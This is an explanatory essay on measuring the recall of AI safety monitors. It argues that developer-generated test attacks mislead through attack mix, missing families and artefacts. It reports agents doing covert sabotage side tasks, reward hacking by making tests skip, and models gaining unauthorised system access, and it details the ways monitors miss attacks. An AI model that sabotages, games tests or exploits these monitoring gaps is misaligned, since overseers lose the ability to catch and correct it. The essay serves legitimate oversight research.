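# When self-generated attacks make misleading test sets for safety monitors

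## What a monitor's recall figure measures

In AI safety, a monitor is a system, usually a language model or a small classifier, that reviews an AI agent's work and flags what looks harmful. An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by running commands, editing files and using the results to decide what to do next. AI companies now use agents for much of their internal work, including some model training and safety research, and they worry that an agent might sabotage that work or access systems without authorization. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes how the company extended its monitoring to most of the internal agent use it had not yet covered.

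Before relying on a monitor, developers usually estimate how much it would catch by measuring its recall, the share of truly harmful transcripts that it flags. Because real harmful transcripts are rare, developers mostly make their own. A self-generated attack is an example of misbehaviour that a monitor's own developer produces to train or test it. A monitor might flag 95% of these attacks but a much smaller share of the harmful things a deployed agent eventually does. The share could also be larger, though this is discussed less often.

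### From transcript to flag

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a short analysis from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes how offline monitoring works. An agent works on a task, producing a transcript that records the run's messages, reasoning, actions and tool results. A separate model, the monitor, reads the transcript and flags suspicious activity. A human reviewer then judges whether the flagged activity is concerning and decides what to do. Because monitoring is offline, meaning it happens after the agent has acted, the monitor can detect a harmful action but cannot prevent it.

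Monitors usually give each transcript a numerical score, which is then used to decide whether to flag it. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) had their monitors score suspicion from 1 to 10, because this worked much better than a yes-or-no question when they could tolerate few false alarms. They entered a 5 if a monitor refused or returned no usable score. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the monitors gave a probability between 0 and 1.

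The monitor flags transcripts whose scores reach a chosen threshold. To set this threshold, METR ran the monitor on innocent runs, in which the agent had only its ordinary task, and picked the value that gave a 5% false positive rate, which is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags.

### Why recall needs a second number

Suppose a company's agents produce 10,000 transcripts in a week and 20 of them are harmful. At a certain threshold the monitor does this:

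| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |

Recall is 18 out of 20, or 90%. The miss rate, also called the false negative rate, is one minus recall, or 10%. The false positive rate is 499 out of 9,980, or 5%. Even with these rates, the reviewers have 517 flags to read, and only about one in 29 marks an actual attack.

If reviewers have time for only 50 flagged transcripts, someone must raise the threshold. Suppose the monitor then flags 30 harmless transcripts and 12 harmful ones, so its false positive rate drops to 0.3% and its recall to 60%. Both 90% and 60% are correct recall figures for this monitor, but at different thresholds. A monitor that flags everything has a recall of 100% and is useless. A recall figure therefore means very little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

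A test's mix of harmful and harmless examples can hide the problem. Storf and colleagues split their datasets evenly between the two, which is a sensible way to measure both recall and the false positive rate. With 1,000 transcripts of each kind, the monitor in the table would produce 900 correct flags and 50 false ones, and a reader might conclude that about 95% of its flags are right. In the imaginary week above, only 3.5% were right, even though recall and the false positive rate were the same, because harmful transcripts were rare. Storf and colleagues expect scheming, by which they mean an AI's covert pursuit of goals its developers do not share, to be so rare that the false positive rate decides whether a monitor is usable at all.

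Measuring that rate requires harmless transcripts, which test sets do not always include. MonitoringBench, which both Anthropic and OpenAI have used, consists of 2,644 successful attack runs by coding agents. *Releasing benign trajectories for MonitoringBench* describes a later supplement of 550 harmless runs, paired with 550 of the attacks and matched on task, format and model. Without this matching, a monitor could separate the two groups by something irrelevant, such as which model wrote the transcript.

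Researchers often summarize a monitor's performance over all thresholds in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful transcript scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Suppose three harmful transcripts score 9, 6 and 3, and four harmless ones score 4, 2, 1 and 1. The harmful transcript scores higher in eleven of the twelve possible pairs (the exception is 3 against 4), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing would give 0.5. But if the reviewers can tolerate no false alarms, the threshold must be above 4, and the monitor catches at most two of the three harmful transcripts.

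So a monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss enough misbehaviour to worry people. On the hand-reviewed runs in METR's *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025), for instance, the best monitors had AUROCs above 0.9, and they caught 80% to 90% of the misbehaviour at a 5% false positive rate. Storf and colleagues address this by measuring only the area where the false positive rate is below 20%, then dividing by 0.20, so that a perfect monitor scores 1.0 and a random one 0.1. Their best monitors scored about 0.86. But 20% is still a high false positive rate, and would mean nearly 2,000 false alarms in the imaginary week.

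A company can also miss an attack that its monitor flags. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins et al., 2026) reproduces METR's four questions about monitoring: which agents the monitor covers, whether agents can break the monitoring system, whether they can hide an attack from the monitor, and whether they can get an attack past human reviewers even after it is flagged. Recall is relevant to the third question. If a monitor covers 90% of runs, flags 90% of the harmful ones it reads, and reviewers recognise 90% of those, the company catches about 73% of harmful runs, assuming the failures are independent. GovAI adds that automated filters after the monitor may discard a correctly flagged transcript.

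### Why harmful examples are scarce

A developer wants to know the monitor's recall on the harmful transcripts that this agent will produce in use, but none exist before deployment. Griffin and colleagues define their target as the probability that the monitor would fail to flag the transcript containing the agent's first dangerous action. Nobody can sample such transcripts in advance. Developers do run alignment tests, which try to provoke bad behaviour under realistic conditions, but a model that is about to be deployed has generally passed them, so the tests have yielded few or no harmful examples.

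Deployment records are of limited help in measuring recall, because a search of them can turn up very few severe cases. In September 2026 Anthropic reported on a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, many from evaluations and training, for cases in which its models had reached the open internet and done harm there. A first pass flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs such as public web addresses, and Claude, the company's own model, reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, in which models had gained unauthorised access to real systems, and nothing else as severe.

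The search covered only one kind of misbehaviour, so it does not show how much misbehaviour there was overall. Still, four cases cannot support a recall figure, because a monitor that catches only half of such incidents would catch all four one time in sixteen.

### Where test examples come from

The cheapest way to get test transcripts is to have a language model write them, which costs little more than the computing time and lets a developer ask for almost any kind of misbehaviour. Storf and colleagues built two systems of this kind and took 1,000 transcripts from each, half of them harmful. In one, a model writes the whole run in a single response, including the tool results, and then revises it while a second model rates how realistic it looks. In the other, one model acts as the agent and another simulates the computer it is working on. A model can also edit an existing transcript. Griffin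 and colleagues did this without running the edited commands, and had a language model judge whether they would still have done the harm. The realism of all these transcripts is in doubt because no real computer responded to the actions in them.

Prompted cases, in which a model is instructed to misbehave and then acts in a working test environment, are somewhat more realistic. For their final test, Storf and colleagues collected 7,500 runs in five such environments. In the harmful half, the agent had an ordinary main task, such as scheduling a meeting, and a secret side task, such as forwarding sensitive emails to an outsider. The researchers deleted the secret instruction from the transcript before giving it to the monitor, and a program checked whether the agent had completed the side task.

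This makes the labels reliable, but the environments take a lot of work to build, and the researchers discarded about 49% of the runs with a side task because the agent had not completed it. Discarding these runs also narrows what the recall figure covers. Griffin and colleagues likewise count only completed side tasks in their main measure, so it excludes failed attempts, which a monitor would also encounter in deployment.

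Both kinds of example are off-policy. Text is on-policy if the deployed model wrote it under its normal instructions, and off-policy otherwise. Griffin and colleagues stress that text from the same model can still be off-policy. Changing the instructions, retraining the model or editing the transcript afterwards may produce text that the model would practically never write in ordinary use. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) says that in any alignment test, the measured risk can differ from the risk in deployment if the test responses come from a different distribution than the model's own, and that the size of the difference cannot in general be determined from a fixed collection of off-policy text.

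Natural cases are misbehaviour that nobody asked for, which someone finds in training, evaluation or use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports on a search for them in 8,600 real transcripts, some from a public dataset and some from the research team's own coding agents. One advantage of natural cases is that the model has no staged scenario to recognise. The effort goes into finding examples and agreeing on what they are, rather than making them, and this can take a lot of human reading. METR's dataset involved 2,690 runs reviewed by hand. Natural cases also become outdated. Griffin and colleagues point out that an earlier model's behaviour in real use, though on-policy for that model, is off-policy for its successor.

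The remaining source is attacks by outsiders. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the company's internal monitoring and security systems. In October it reported a three-week test of OpenAI's monitoring by a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Such exercises require access to confidential systems and people who are in short supply, and they mainly produce a list of weaknesses. To get a recall figure, somebody also has to choose a fixed set of attempts and count how many the monitor flagged.

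Prompted cases and transcripts that a model wrote or edited are self-generated attacks if the monitor's developer produced them. Natural cases and outsiders' attacks are not. Storf and colleagues built both their monitors and their test sets, so their attacks are self-generated. Griffin and colleagues also used prompting and editing, but they were outsiders because OpenAI had built and formerly used the monitor they tested. Many of the difficulties with self-generated attacks come from the generator, meaning the people, prompts, models and editing steps that produce them, so an outsider with a similar generator will run into some of the same difficulties.

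### Reward hacking

Severe natural cases may be rare, but reward hacking, a milder kind of misbehaviour, occurs often enough to study, and much of the evidence on monitors concerns it. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an agent in training that was told to make half-finished software pass all its unit tests, which are small programs that check whether the code works. The agent planned and added a few lines that made the testing tool skip every test, so no test failed even though the software was still unfinished and did not work.

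Nobody had told the agent to cheat, so this is a natural case. It was also not unusual, since during the same training the agent found two hacks that worked in nearly all of its training environments until staff noticed and fixed the bugs behind them.

A monitor's recall on reward hacking may be a poor guide to its recall on sabotage or theft, because an agent that games a test to finish its task may have no reason to hide this from the monitor, while a saboteur does. Storf and colleagues deliberately kept reward hacking separate, choosing side tasks too plainly harmful to be confused with it.

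### From the test set to deployment

The gap between a test and deployment can be written down quite simply. Let m(t) be the probability that the monitor flags a transcript t at the chosen threshold. Let Q be the distribution of harmful transcripts in the test set, and P the distribution of those that the agent will produce in deployment. Then

recall in the test = the average of m(t) over Q

recall in deployment = the average of m(t) over P

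Both lines use the same monitor but different transcripts, and the developer has only Q, not P. The two figures can differ by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the largest difference between any set of transcripts' probability under P and under Q. If P and Q are nearly the same, the test figure is a good forecast. If they have nothing in common, the distance is 1, and a recall of 95% in the test is compatible with anything from 0 to 100% in deployment.

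The test figure can still be useful if P and Q differ. It would be enough for the monitor to flag both at about the same rate, which could happen even if the transcripts look quite different to a human reader. For some purposes, it would be enough for the test attacks to be harder to catch than the real ones, since the test figure would then be a lower bound on recall in deployment. But either claim needs support from outside the test. Griffin and colleagues call this support a legitimacy argument, an explicit case for why results on stand-ins justify a conclusion about deployment, and they regard making a convincing one as an open problem.

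In their own measurements, the same monitor on the same tasks missed anywhere from less than 1% to 23% of attacks, depending on how they had produced the attacks. Each figure is accurate for the examples it was measured on. Whether a recall figure also describes deployment depends on what the examples are like and how they were made.

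## How the mix of attacks changes measured recall

A monitor rarely catches every kind of misbehaviour equally well. It might flag nearly every agent that skips its tests, but hardly any that slip a subtle weakness into working code. Its overall recall therefore depends on the proportion of each kind in the test set. A developer who generates the attacks determines that mix, often unintentionally.

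### Recall as a weighted average

Suppose that harmful transcripts fall into a few families, meaning groups of attacks that work in broadly the same way. For each family, let r be the monitor's recall on it, q its share of the test attacks and p its share of the harmful transcripts in deployment. If r is the same in both places, then

measured recall = q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + q₃r₃ + ...

deployed recall = p₁r₁ + p₂r₂ + p₃r₃ + ...

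These are the averages of m(t) over Q and P, worked out family by family. Here is an invented example with four families:

| Family | Recall (r) | Share of test (q) | Share of deployment (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping tests | 98% | 60% | 20% |
| Hard-coding the expected answers | 90% | 30% | 20% |
| Copying out private data | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Subtle sabotage of code | 20% | 0% | 30% |

In the test, recall is 0.6 × 98 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 + 0 × 20, or 91.8%. In deployment, it is 0.2 × 98 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 20, or 61.6%. With the same threshold, the same monitor misses 8.2% of attacks in the test and 38.4% in deployment.

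The test can also underestimate recall. If the developer had tested on the right-hand mix and the agent then mostly skipped tests, measured recall would be 61.6% and real recall 91.8%. This could easily happen to a developer who works hard to invent difficult attacks.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found a similar effect with real monitors in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, which compared several versions of one open model. They trained some versions to follow a written set of principles, which included never gaming an evaluation, and then trained these and the original in coding environments that rewarded cheating. All of them learned to cheat. Three language-model monitors, each with its threshold set for a 2% false positive rate, then read the hacks. On a set of bug-fixing tasks that were impossible to pass honestly, all three monitors caught a smaller share of the hacks by the models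 trained on principles. The monitors were the same for every model, but the models trained on principles appear to have cheated on different tasks, where cheating is harder to spot.

Large benchmarks have the same problem, because their mix depends on which datasets happened to exist. Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested six language models as monitors on 5,021 examples from six public datasets of reward hacking and harmless work. The best had an AUROC of 0.962 on the whole collection. Two of the datasets, METR's MALT and a set of coding-agent runs called TRACE, contain long transcripts with tool use, which of the examples in the collection are the most like what a deployed monitor would read. But at the same threshold, the four strongest monitors with results for every dataset had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower on these two datasets than on the rest.

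It is hard to know why, since the datasets also differ in their tasks, their length and the way people labelled them. A weaker fifth monitor was more accurate on MALT and TRACE than on the other datasets, so a mix that is hard for one monitor may be easy for another.

A pooled score can also barely reflect how well a monitor detects a whole family of attacks. Of the 5,021 examples, about 45% concern answers that exploit a grader's stylistic preferences, and at most 43 (under 1%) concern tampering with the test environment. The four strongest monitors classified only 54% to 72% of those 43 correctly. If they had misclassified all of them, their overall accuracy would have dropped by less than a percentage point.

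A test restricted to one family of attacks avoids this dilution, but it can be just as misleading about the other families. In *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), recall on one kind of coding hack was 1.7 to 14.8 points higher than recall on all hacks together, because the monitor flagged the other kinds less often.

### Correcting the proportions

A developer who knows the deployment mix can correct for the difference with importance weighting, a standard method that counts each test result p/q times instead of once. In the example, each skipped-test attack counts a third as much as before, each hard-coded answer two thirds as much, and each data theft three times as much. These families make up 70% of deployed attacks, and their weighted results add up to 55.6 points, so the monitor's recall on that 70% is 55.6/0.7, or about 79.4%.

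Of the 30.2 points between measured and deployed recall, 12.4 came from the wrong proportions of known families, and importance weighting removes them. The other 17.8 came from sabotage. Importance weighting can't remove these because the test set contains no sabotage, so the weight would be 0.3 divided by zero. The method requires overlap, meaning that the test set contains the kinds of attack that occur in deployment.

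Even where reweighting works, it makes the recall estimate less precise. In a test of 1,000 attacks in the proportions above, reweighting raises the standard error from about 0.8 percentage points to about 2.2, because the 100 data-theft attacks now carry 43% of the weight. A developer who expects to reweight should therefore make more examples of the families that will get more weight, even if this makes the raw average meaningless.

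The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows p before deployment. An evaluator can calculate recall for several plausible mixes and report the range. If they know nothing about the mix, they can conclude only that overall recall on the three tested families is between 60% and 98%, the lowest and highest recalls of the individual families. This is a reason to consider recall on the worst family as well as the average.

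### Easy examples within a family

So far r has been the same in the test and in deployment, but it can differ. Suppose the agent's hard-coded answers are less obvious than the blatant ones in the test, so the monitor catches 90% of the hard-coded answers in the test but only 70% of the agent's. Deployed recall then falls by another 4 points, to 57.6%, even though the family's label and share are both correct.

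One could split the family into blatant and subtle hard-coding and reweight again, but this would leave fewer examples of each, require knowing what share of attacks each makes up in deployment, and assume that someone has noticed which differences affect what the monitor catches.

Medical researchers have long known this problem as spectrum bias. An easy way to study a diagnostic test is to try it on people already known to have a disease and on a separate group of healthy people. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that the patients in such studies tend to be the sickest and the controls the healthiest. The test then appears to have higher sensitivity (the medical term for recall) and fewer false positives than it would among people whose diagnosis is uncertain.

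Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect across 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a positive result in people with the disease divided by the odds in people without it. Studies with separate groups of patients and controls gave odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of an ordinary clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5).

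For example, if a test has a reported recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%, the odds of a positive result are 9 to 1 among the sick and 1 to 9 among the healthy, so the odds ratio is 81. If the true odds ratio is 27 and the false positive rate is still 10%, the true recall is only 75%. In a real study, some of the error would usually be in the false positive rate instead. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* (2013) also found consistent evidence that this study design affects results, and that biases of this general sort tend to affect recall more than the false positive rate.

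The bias does not always show up. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a review of a genetic test, reports that excluding studies whose controls were not suspected of having the disease did not materially change the test's measured accuracy. But only five studies remained, and their estimated sensitivity of 80% had a confidence interval from 59% to 92%, so a fairly large bias could have gone unnoticed. The bias can also run in the opposite direction. If doctors leave obvious cases out of a study because they see no need for the invasive definitive examination, the test will look worse than it is.

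The parallel with monitors is close, though it doesn't tell us how large the error is. A developer who asks a model for examples of sabotage and routine examples of honest work may get the equivalent of very sick patients and very healthy volunteers. Both groups would lack borderline transcripts, such as a clumsy bug fix that might be deliberate sabotage.

### Families that the test lacks

The test cannot measure recall on attack families it doesn't include, but it can put bounds on deployed recall. If a share u of deployed attacks belongs to missing families and the monitor's recall on the rest is R, then deployed recall lies between (1 − u)R, if the monitor misses every attack from the missing families, and (1 − u)R + u, if it catches them all. In the example, u is 30% and R is 79.4%, so deployed recall is between 55.6% and 85.6%. The true value is 61.6%, but the test provides no evidence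 for that figure over 80%.

The width of the range is always u, however many attacks of the familiar kinds the developer adds. Even this is optimistic because it assumes that the developer knows u, and someone who has never thought of a family of attacks will usually not have set aside a share for it.

A larger test set barely lowers the worst-case miss rate in deployment if the generator never produces some families of attack. Suppose a monitor flags all 300 attacks from some generator. If its true miss rate on such attacks were m, the chance of no misses in 300 independent attacks would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once m exceeds about 1%. So, with 95% confidence, the monitor misses at most about 1% of attacks from that generator. But if the generator produces only the families that make up 70% of deployed attacks, the monitor could miss all of the other 30%, and its miss rate in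 deployment could be as high as 0.7 × 1% + 30%, or 30.7%. With 3,000 attacks and no misses, the worst case would improve only to about 30.1%.

Even the 1% figure assumes that the attacks are independent. If the 300 attacks are near-copies of ten ideas, they may provide little more evidence than ten attacks would, and ten attacks without a miss are consistent with a miss rate as high as about 26%.

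The best-known measurement of how new families can affect a classifier comes from malware research. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) retested published Android malware classifiers on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious. The usual method was to shuffle the apps, split them into ten parts, and test on each part after training on the other nine. Two of the classifiers had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83 this way. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct. When the same classifiers were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, their scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32.

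Malware comes in families of close variants, and a random shuffle is likely to put at least one member of every family in the training data. A classifier in real use won't have trained on any members of a family that first appears next year. New families probably don't explain the whole drop in F1, because old families also change over time and F1 counts false alarms as well as misses. But the drop is too big to ignore, and the realistic test also changed how the three classifiers ranked. The one with the best published score did worst, and a deep-learning classifier did best.

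An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that classifiers may perform inconsistently over time even after retraining.

Recall stayed the same when Pendlebury and colleagues varied the proportion of malware in the test set. A test of recall therefore doesn't need a realistic ratio of harmful to harmless transcripts, but it does need a realistic mix of attacks among the harmful ones.

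### Trying to estimate rare exploits

A developer could perhaps estimate the deployment shares directly by measuring how likely a model is to commit each kind of misbehaviour, but serious misbehaviour may be too rare to observe. Importance sampling, which is closely related to importance weighting, might help. A researcher steers the model towards misbehaviour, counts how often it follows through, and scales each success down according to how unlikely the model was to start that way by itself.

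EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, tried this on reward hacking. Its researchers generated 1,200 coding problems, each with an automatic checker that had one of 26 kinds of flaw. They trained an open model, GPT-OSS-20b, on examples of some kinds of exploit and tested it on others, saving copies (checkpoints) along the way. To steer it, they trained a second copy, the donor, to give exploitative solutions without any reasoning. They then let the donor reason, and gave the first few words of its reasoning to the original model to continue. For each problem, the estimated exploit rate is the average over all attempts of

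E × p(y) / q(y)

where E is 1 if the attempt ended in a successful exploit and 0 otherwise, p(y) is the probability that the original model would have begun with the opening y, and q(y) is the probability that the donor would. For comparison, the researchers also measured the true rate by letting the model attempt each problem without steering, 64 times at the early checkpoints. Here are some of the results, as exploits per million attempts:

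| Checkpoint | Estimated | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 290 |
| 6 | 50 | 3,000 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4,500 |
| 44 | 12,000 | 66,000 |
| 100 | 1,100,000 | 440,000 |

Early in training, the estimates were too low by a factor of several hundred to about 100,000. The first measured rate is uncertain, as it rests on two exploits in around 10,000 attempts. Late in training, the estimates were too high and even exceeded one exploit per attempt, but by then exploits were so common that the method wasn't needed.

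In theory, the formula is unbiased as long as the donor could produce every opening that the original model could. This overlap condition formally held, but the donor hardly ever wrote the openings that most often led to exploits. It tended to reason about exploiting the checker from the start, whereas 62.5% of the unsteered exploits at checkpoint 15 had no exploit-related words in their reasoning and looked like accidents. Overlap that exists only in principle doesn't help with a realistic number of samples. This seems likely to be a common problem for self-generated attacks, since people who set out to write an attack usually write a deliberate one.

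The trend in the estimates was much more informative than their level. EleutherAI used the first few checkpoints to predict which kinds of exploit would eventually appear in more than 10% of attempts, and the ranking was perfect (AUROC 1.0). When Claude rather than the donor wrote the openings, the AUROC was 0.52, about the same as guessing.

However, there were only 16 cases to rank. Exploits never became common in ten of them, and eight of those ten came from models that had not been trained on exploits. EleutherAI itself considers the prediction task too easy. If the result holds in real reinforcement learning, it could help a developer decide which families to add to a test set, but not how to weight them.

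### Leaving out one generator or family at a time

A developer can't test a monitor on attacks that nobody has thought of. It is possible, however, to measure how the monitor does on attacks that played no part in building it, and to do this several times over. The procedure goes like this:

1. Sort the test attacks by generator, and separately by family. Keep variants of the same attack together.
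2. Set one group aside and build the monitor using only the others. This covers training, but also writing the monitor's instructions, picking examples to show it and choosing between versions.
3. Set the threshold on harmless transcripts, without looking at the group set aside.
4. Measure recall on that group, and note how many attacks it contains.
5. Put the group back, take out the next one and start again.
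6. Report the recall on every group, along with the overall average.

Recall measured on a small group of attacks is imprecise. With 50 attacks and a measured recall of 60%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied this method to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information or instructions hidden in an email that an AI assistant will read. These classifiers were probes, which use a language model's internal activity instead of its text. Fomin collected about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the AUROC was 0.996. When Fomin left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. With three other language models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points.

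The individual results are more worrying than the average. Across the six datasets that contained only attacks, the classifier's recall ranged from 42.8% to 98.9% at the same threshold. The highest recall was on attacks hidden in the output of an agent's tools, but a probe on a smaller model caught none of the attacks in that dataset. So one monitor's high recall on a left-out group doesn't show that the group is easy for other monitors.

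An attack's family was a poor guide to how hard it was to detect. Average recall differed by only about nine points between families, but on two datasets of straightforward harmful requests it was 90.8% and 42.8%. A developer who had made attacks like those in the first dataset and considered "harmful requests" covered would have greatly overestimated recall on the second. It therefore makes sense to leave out generators as well as families, because two generators can produce the same kind of attack and still differ in wording, format and subtlety, including traces of how they made it.

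But leaving out whole categories of attack is useful too. When Fomin removed both datasets of harmful requests from training at once, average recall on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training on each had helped the classifier recognise the other. Removing any of the other categories made little difference.

More varied training data does not reliably solve the problem. Quan and colleagues trained a small language model on five of their six datasets to detect reward hacking and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with each dataset held out. The average AUROC was 0.895, compared with 0.859 for the untrained model, but the change ranged from a rise of 0.239 on one dataset to a fall of 0.140 on another. When examples from all six datasets appeared in both training and test, the AUROC was 0.997, so that test alone would have hidden both the lower average on unseen datasets and the case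 where training made the monitor worse.

Some attack families can substitute for each other. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that a detector trained on either flattery of the user or padded answers could detect both, but that gaming of code tests needed its own training data. Such overlap could help evaluators decide which families to leave out of a test, although they would have to check it for each monitor.

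In Fomin's experiments, giving small datasets more weight in training lowered accuracy on left-out datasets by half a point to a point. Five other standard remedies, such as removing the parts of the model's internal activity that identify the dataset, did not close the gap either.

Each round tests a monitor built without one of the groups, while the deployed monitor is built with all of them. The results therefore describe how well the developer's method of building monitors handles a new group. If the monitor is just a language model with fixed instructions, there is nothing to retrain, and the procedure mostly amounts to reporting recall by group, provided that nobody adjusted the instructions after seeing the results.

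The groups may also be more alike than they look. If one team made all of them with the same model, the left-out group differs little from the others, and Fomin warns that the method then understates how much performance drops in deployment. If the groups are unlike real attacks, the method could understate or overstate the drop. Leaving out fixed groups also does not address attackers who study the monitor and adapt to it.

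The procedure can only leave out types of attack that somebody has included. In the invented example, a developer who had never thought of sabotage could leave out skipped tests, hard-coded answers and data theft in turn, and get a respectable recall on each. The developer would not learn from these results that the monitor catches only 20% of sabotage, or that sabotage makes up 30% of the attacks it will face.

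## Signs in a test attack that it was made for a test

A test set can contain the right kinds of attack in the right proportions and still give a wrong estimate of the monitor's recall, because the monitor may react to something that only test attacks contain. An artefact is a feature of a test example that comes from how it was made rather than from the behaviour it represents. Artefacts can make an attack easier or harder to catch, and it is often difficult to predict which.

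### Wording left over from the instructions

Deleting the secret instruction from a prompted case doesn't remove every trace of it, because the agent tends to repeat the instruction's wording in what it writes. Griffin and colleagues found that their agents often mentioned a "side task" in their reasoning. The phrase can also appear in code comments and variable names, so hiding the reasoning from the monitor doesn't solve the problem.

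An agent that mentions a "side task" looks to the monitor like it is working on a secret job that nobody gave it. Monitors often quoted the phrase when they explained their verdicts. An agent that decided on its own to commit sabotage would probably not call it a side task, so the monitor may be detecting the wording rather than the harm.

The prompt's description of the harm can also leak into the transcript. An agent told to "exfiltrate" a model's weights is likely to repeat that word, which makes the monitor more likely to flag the transcript. A developer can easily ban the phrase "side task", but removing all the language the prompt used to describe the harm is much harder.

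Both artefacts raise measured recall. Suppose 40% of the test attacks contain leftover wording, and the monitor flags 98% of those and 70% of the rest. Measured recall is 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 70%, or 81.2%. If real attacks never contain the wording but are otherwise the same, recall in deployment is 70%.

An artefact can also lower recall. Some of Griffin and colleagues' prompts presented the harmful task as an ordinary user request, and the agent wrote as though the user had asked for it. The monitor's input contained no such request. In some cases the monitor identified the behaviour as odd but classed it as innocent, on the grounds that the agent must have instructions hidden from the monitor, or that it had hallucinated an instruction and made an honest mistake. Whether these misses show a real weakness depends on how often deployed agents hallucinate instructions in this way. If they rarely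 do, the test understates the monitor's recall.

Griffin and colleagues do not establish how much artefacts change the miss rate overall, or in which direction. They also describe a real incident in which the agent's own mistaken reasoning misled a monitor in a way no published test attack had reproduced. Removing every known artefact would therefore not be enough to make test attacks representative.

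Artefacts in the harmless transcripts matter as well, because developers use those transcripts to set the monitor's threshold. If simulated harmless work is tidier than real work, few transcripts will look suspicious, and the developer can choose a low threshold that catches many attacks. In deployment, the same threshold produces too many false alarms. Someone then has to raise it, which lowers recall below the figure from the test.

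### Whether a transcript looks real

One response is to make test transcripts more realistic, which requires a way to measure realism. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, studied one such measure, the realism win rate, for audits rather than monitors. Their audits used Petri, a tool in which one language model (the auditor) tests another (the target) by playing the user and making up the results of the target's tool calls. Realism matters in these audits because a target that recognises an audit may behave better than it otherwise would.

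A third model judges pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and picks the one that looks more real. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit. A judge that could not tell the two apart would pick the audit half the time.

Kissane and colleagues ran 50 audits in which a coding agent had to fix a program without changing its tests, one of which was impossible to pass. The judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the audits with real transcripts from one researcher's use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The average win rate was 4.6%. The team then gave the auditor a library of real system prompts (a deployed model's standing instructions), tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt, which raised the win rate to 32.8%.

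The judge's reasoning suggests why. With the real materials, it called audits "too clean" much less often, and it flagged fewer unrealistic users and less artificial pressure. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a complicated environment is harder for the auditor to track.

In theory, how real test attacks look limits how much recall on them can differ from recall on real attacks. Suppose a perfect judge, one that makes the best possible use of every difference, compares test attacks with real attacks, and the win rate is w. The total variation distance between the two distributions is then at most 1 − 2w, and the two recall figures can differ by no more than that distance. At a win rate of 50%, they must be equal, while at 32.8% they could still differ by up to 34 percentage points.

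But no judge is perfect, and a monitor may react to a difference that the judge overlooks. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 differed dramatically in how well they could spot the same audits. A high win rate may therefore just mean that the judge is weak. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026), each target judged audits of itself. Ordinary audits had a win rate of 3% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 66% with the much smaller Haiku 4.5, which means that Haiku usually found the audits more realistic than real use.

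A low win rate doesn't show that recall is wrong. If the agent has plainly deleted a test, a suspiciously tidy codebase may not affect the monitor's verdict. An exact copy of a real attack might also get a low win rate, because the real transcripts in these comparisons are mostly harmless and judges tend to treat harm itself as a sign of a test. When Kissane and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 pairs in which both transcripts were real, it consistently rated harmful conversations as less realistic than ordinary ones.

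Making audits more realistic can also change what the target does. Kissane and colleagues saw no significant change in how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tests, but Ahlqvist and colleagues did see changes in behavior. Their auditor drafted several versions of each step, revised them using criticism from a copy of the target, and kept the one that looked most like real use. This raised the win rate from 2% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 1% to 6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It also made the audits longer, more gradual and less overt. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm that was part of routine work, whereas in the original audits the harm was stated openly and the model refused. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for.

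A monitor's recall could easily differ on these new transcripts, but it would be hard to know whether fewer artefacts or a different mix of misbehaviour caused the difference. Neither team measured a monitor's recall, so the link between realism and recall still rests on argument. The transcripts are also still far from realistic. When Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits from the opening messages of 50 real coding sessions, so that the task was the same, the best single technique still had a win rate below 20% with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

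### Attacks on a simulated air base

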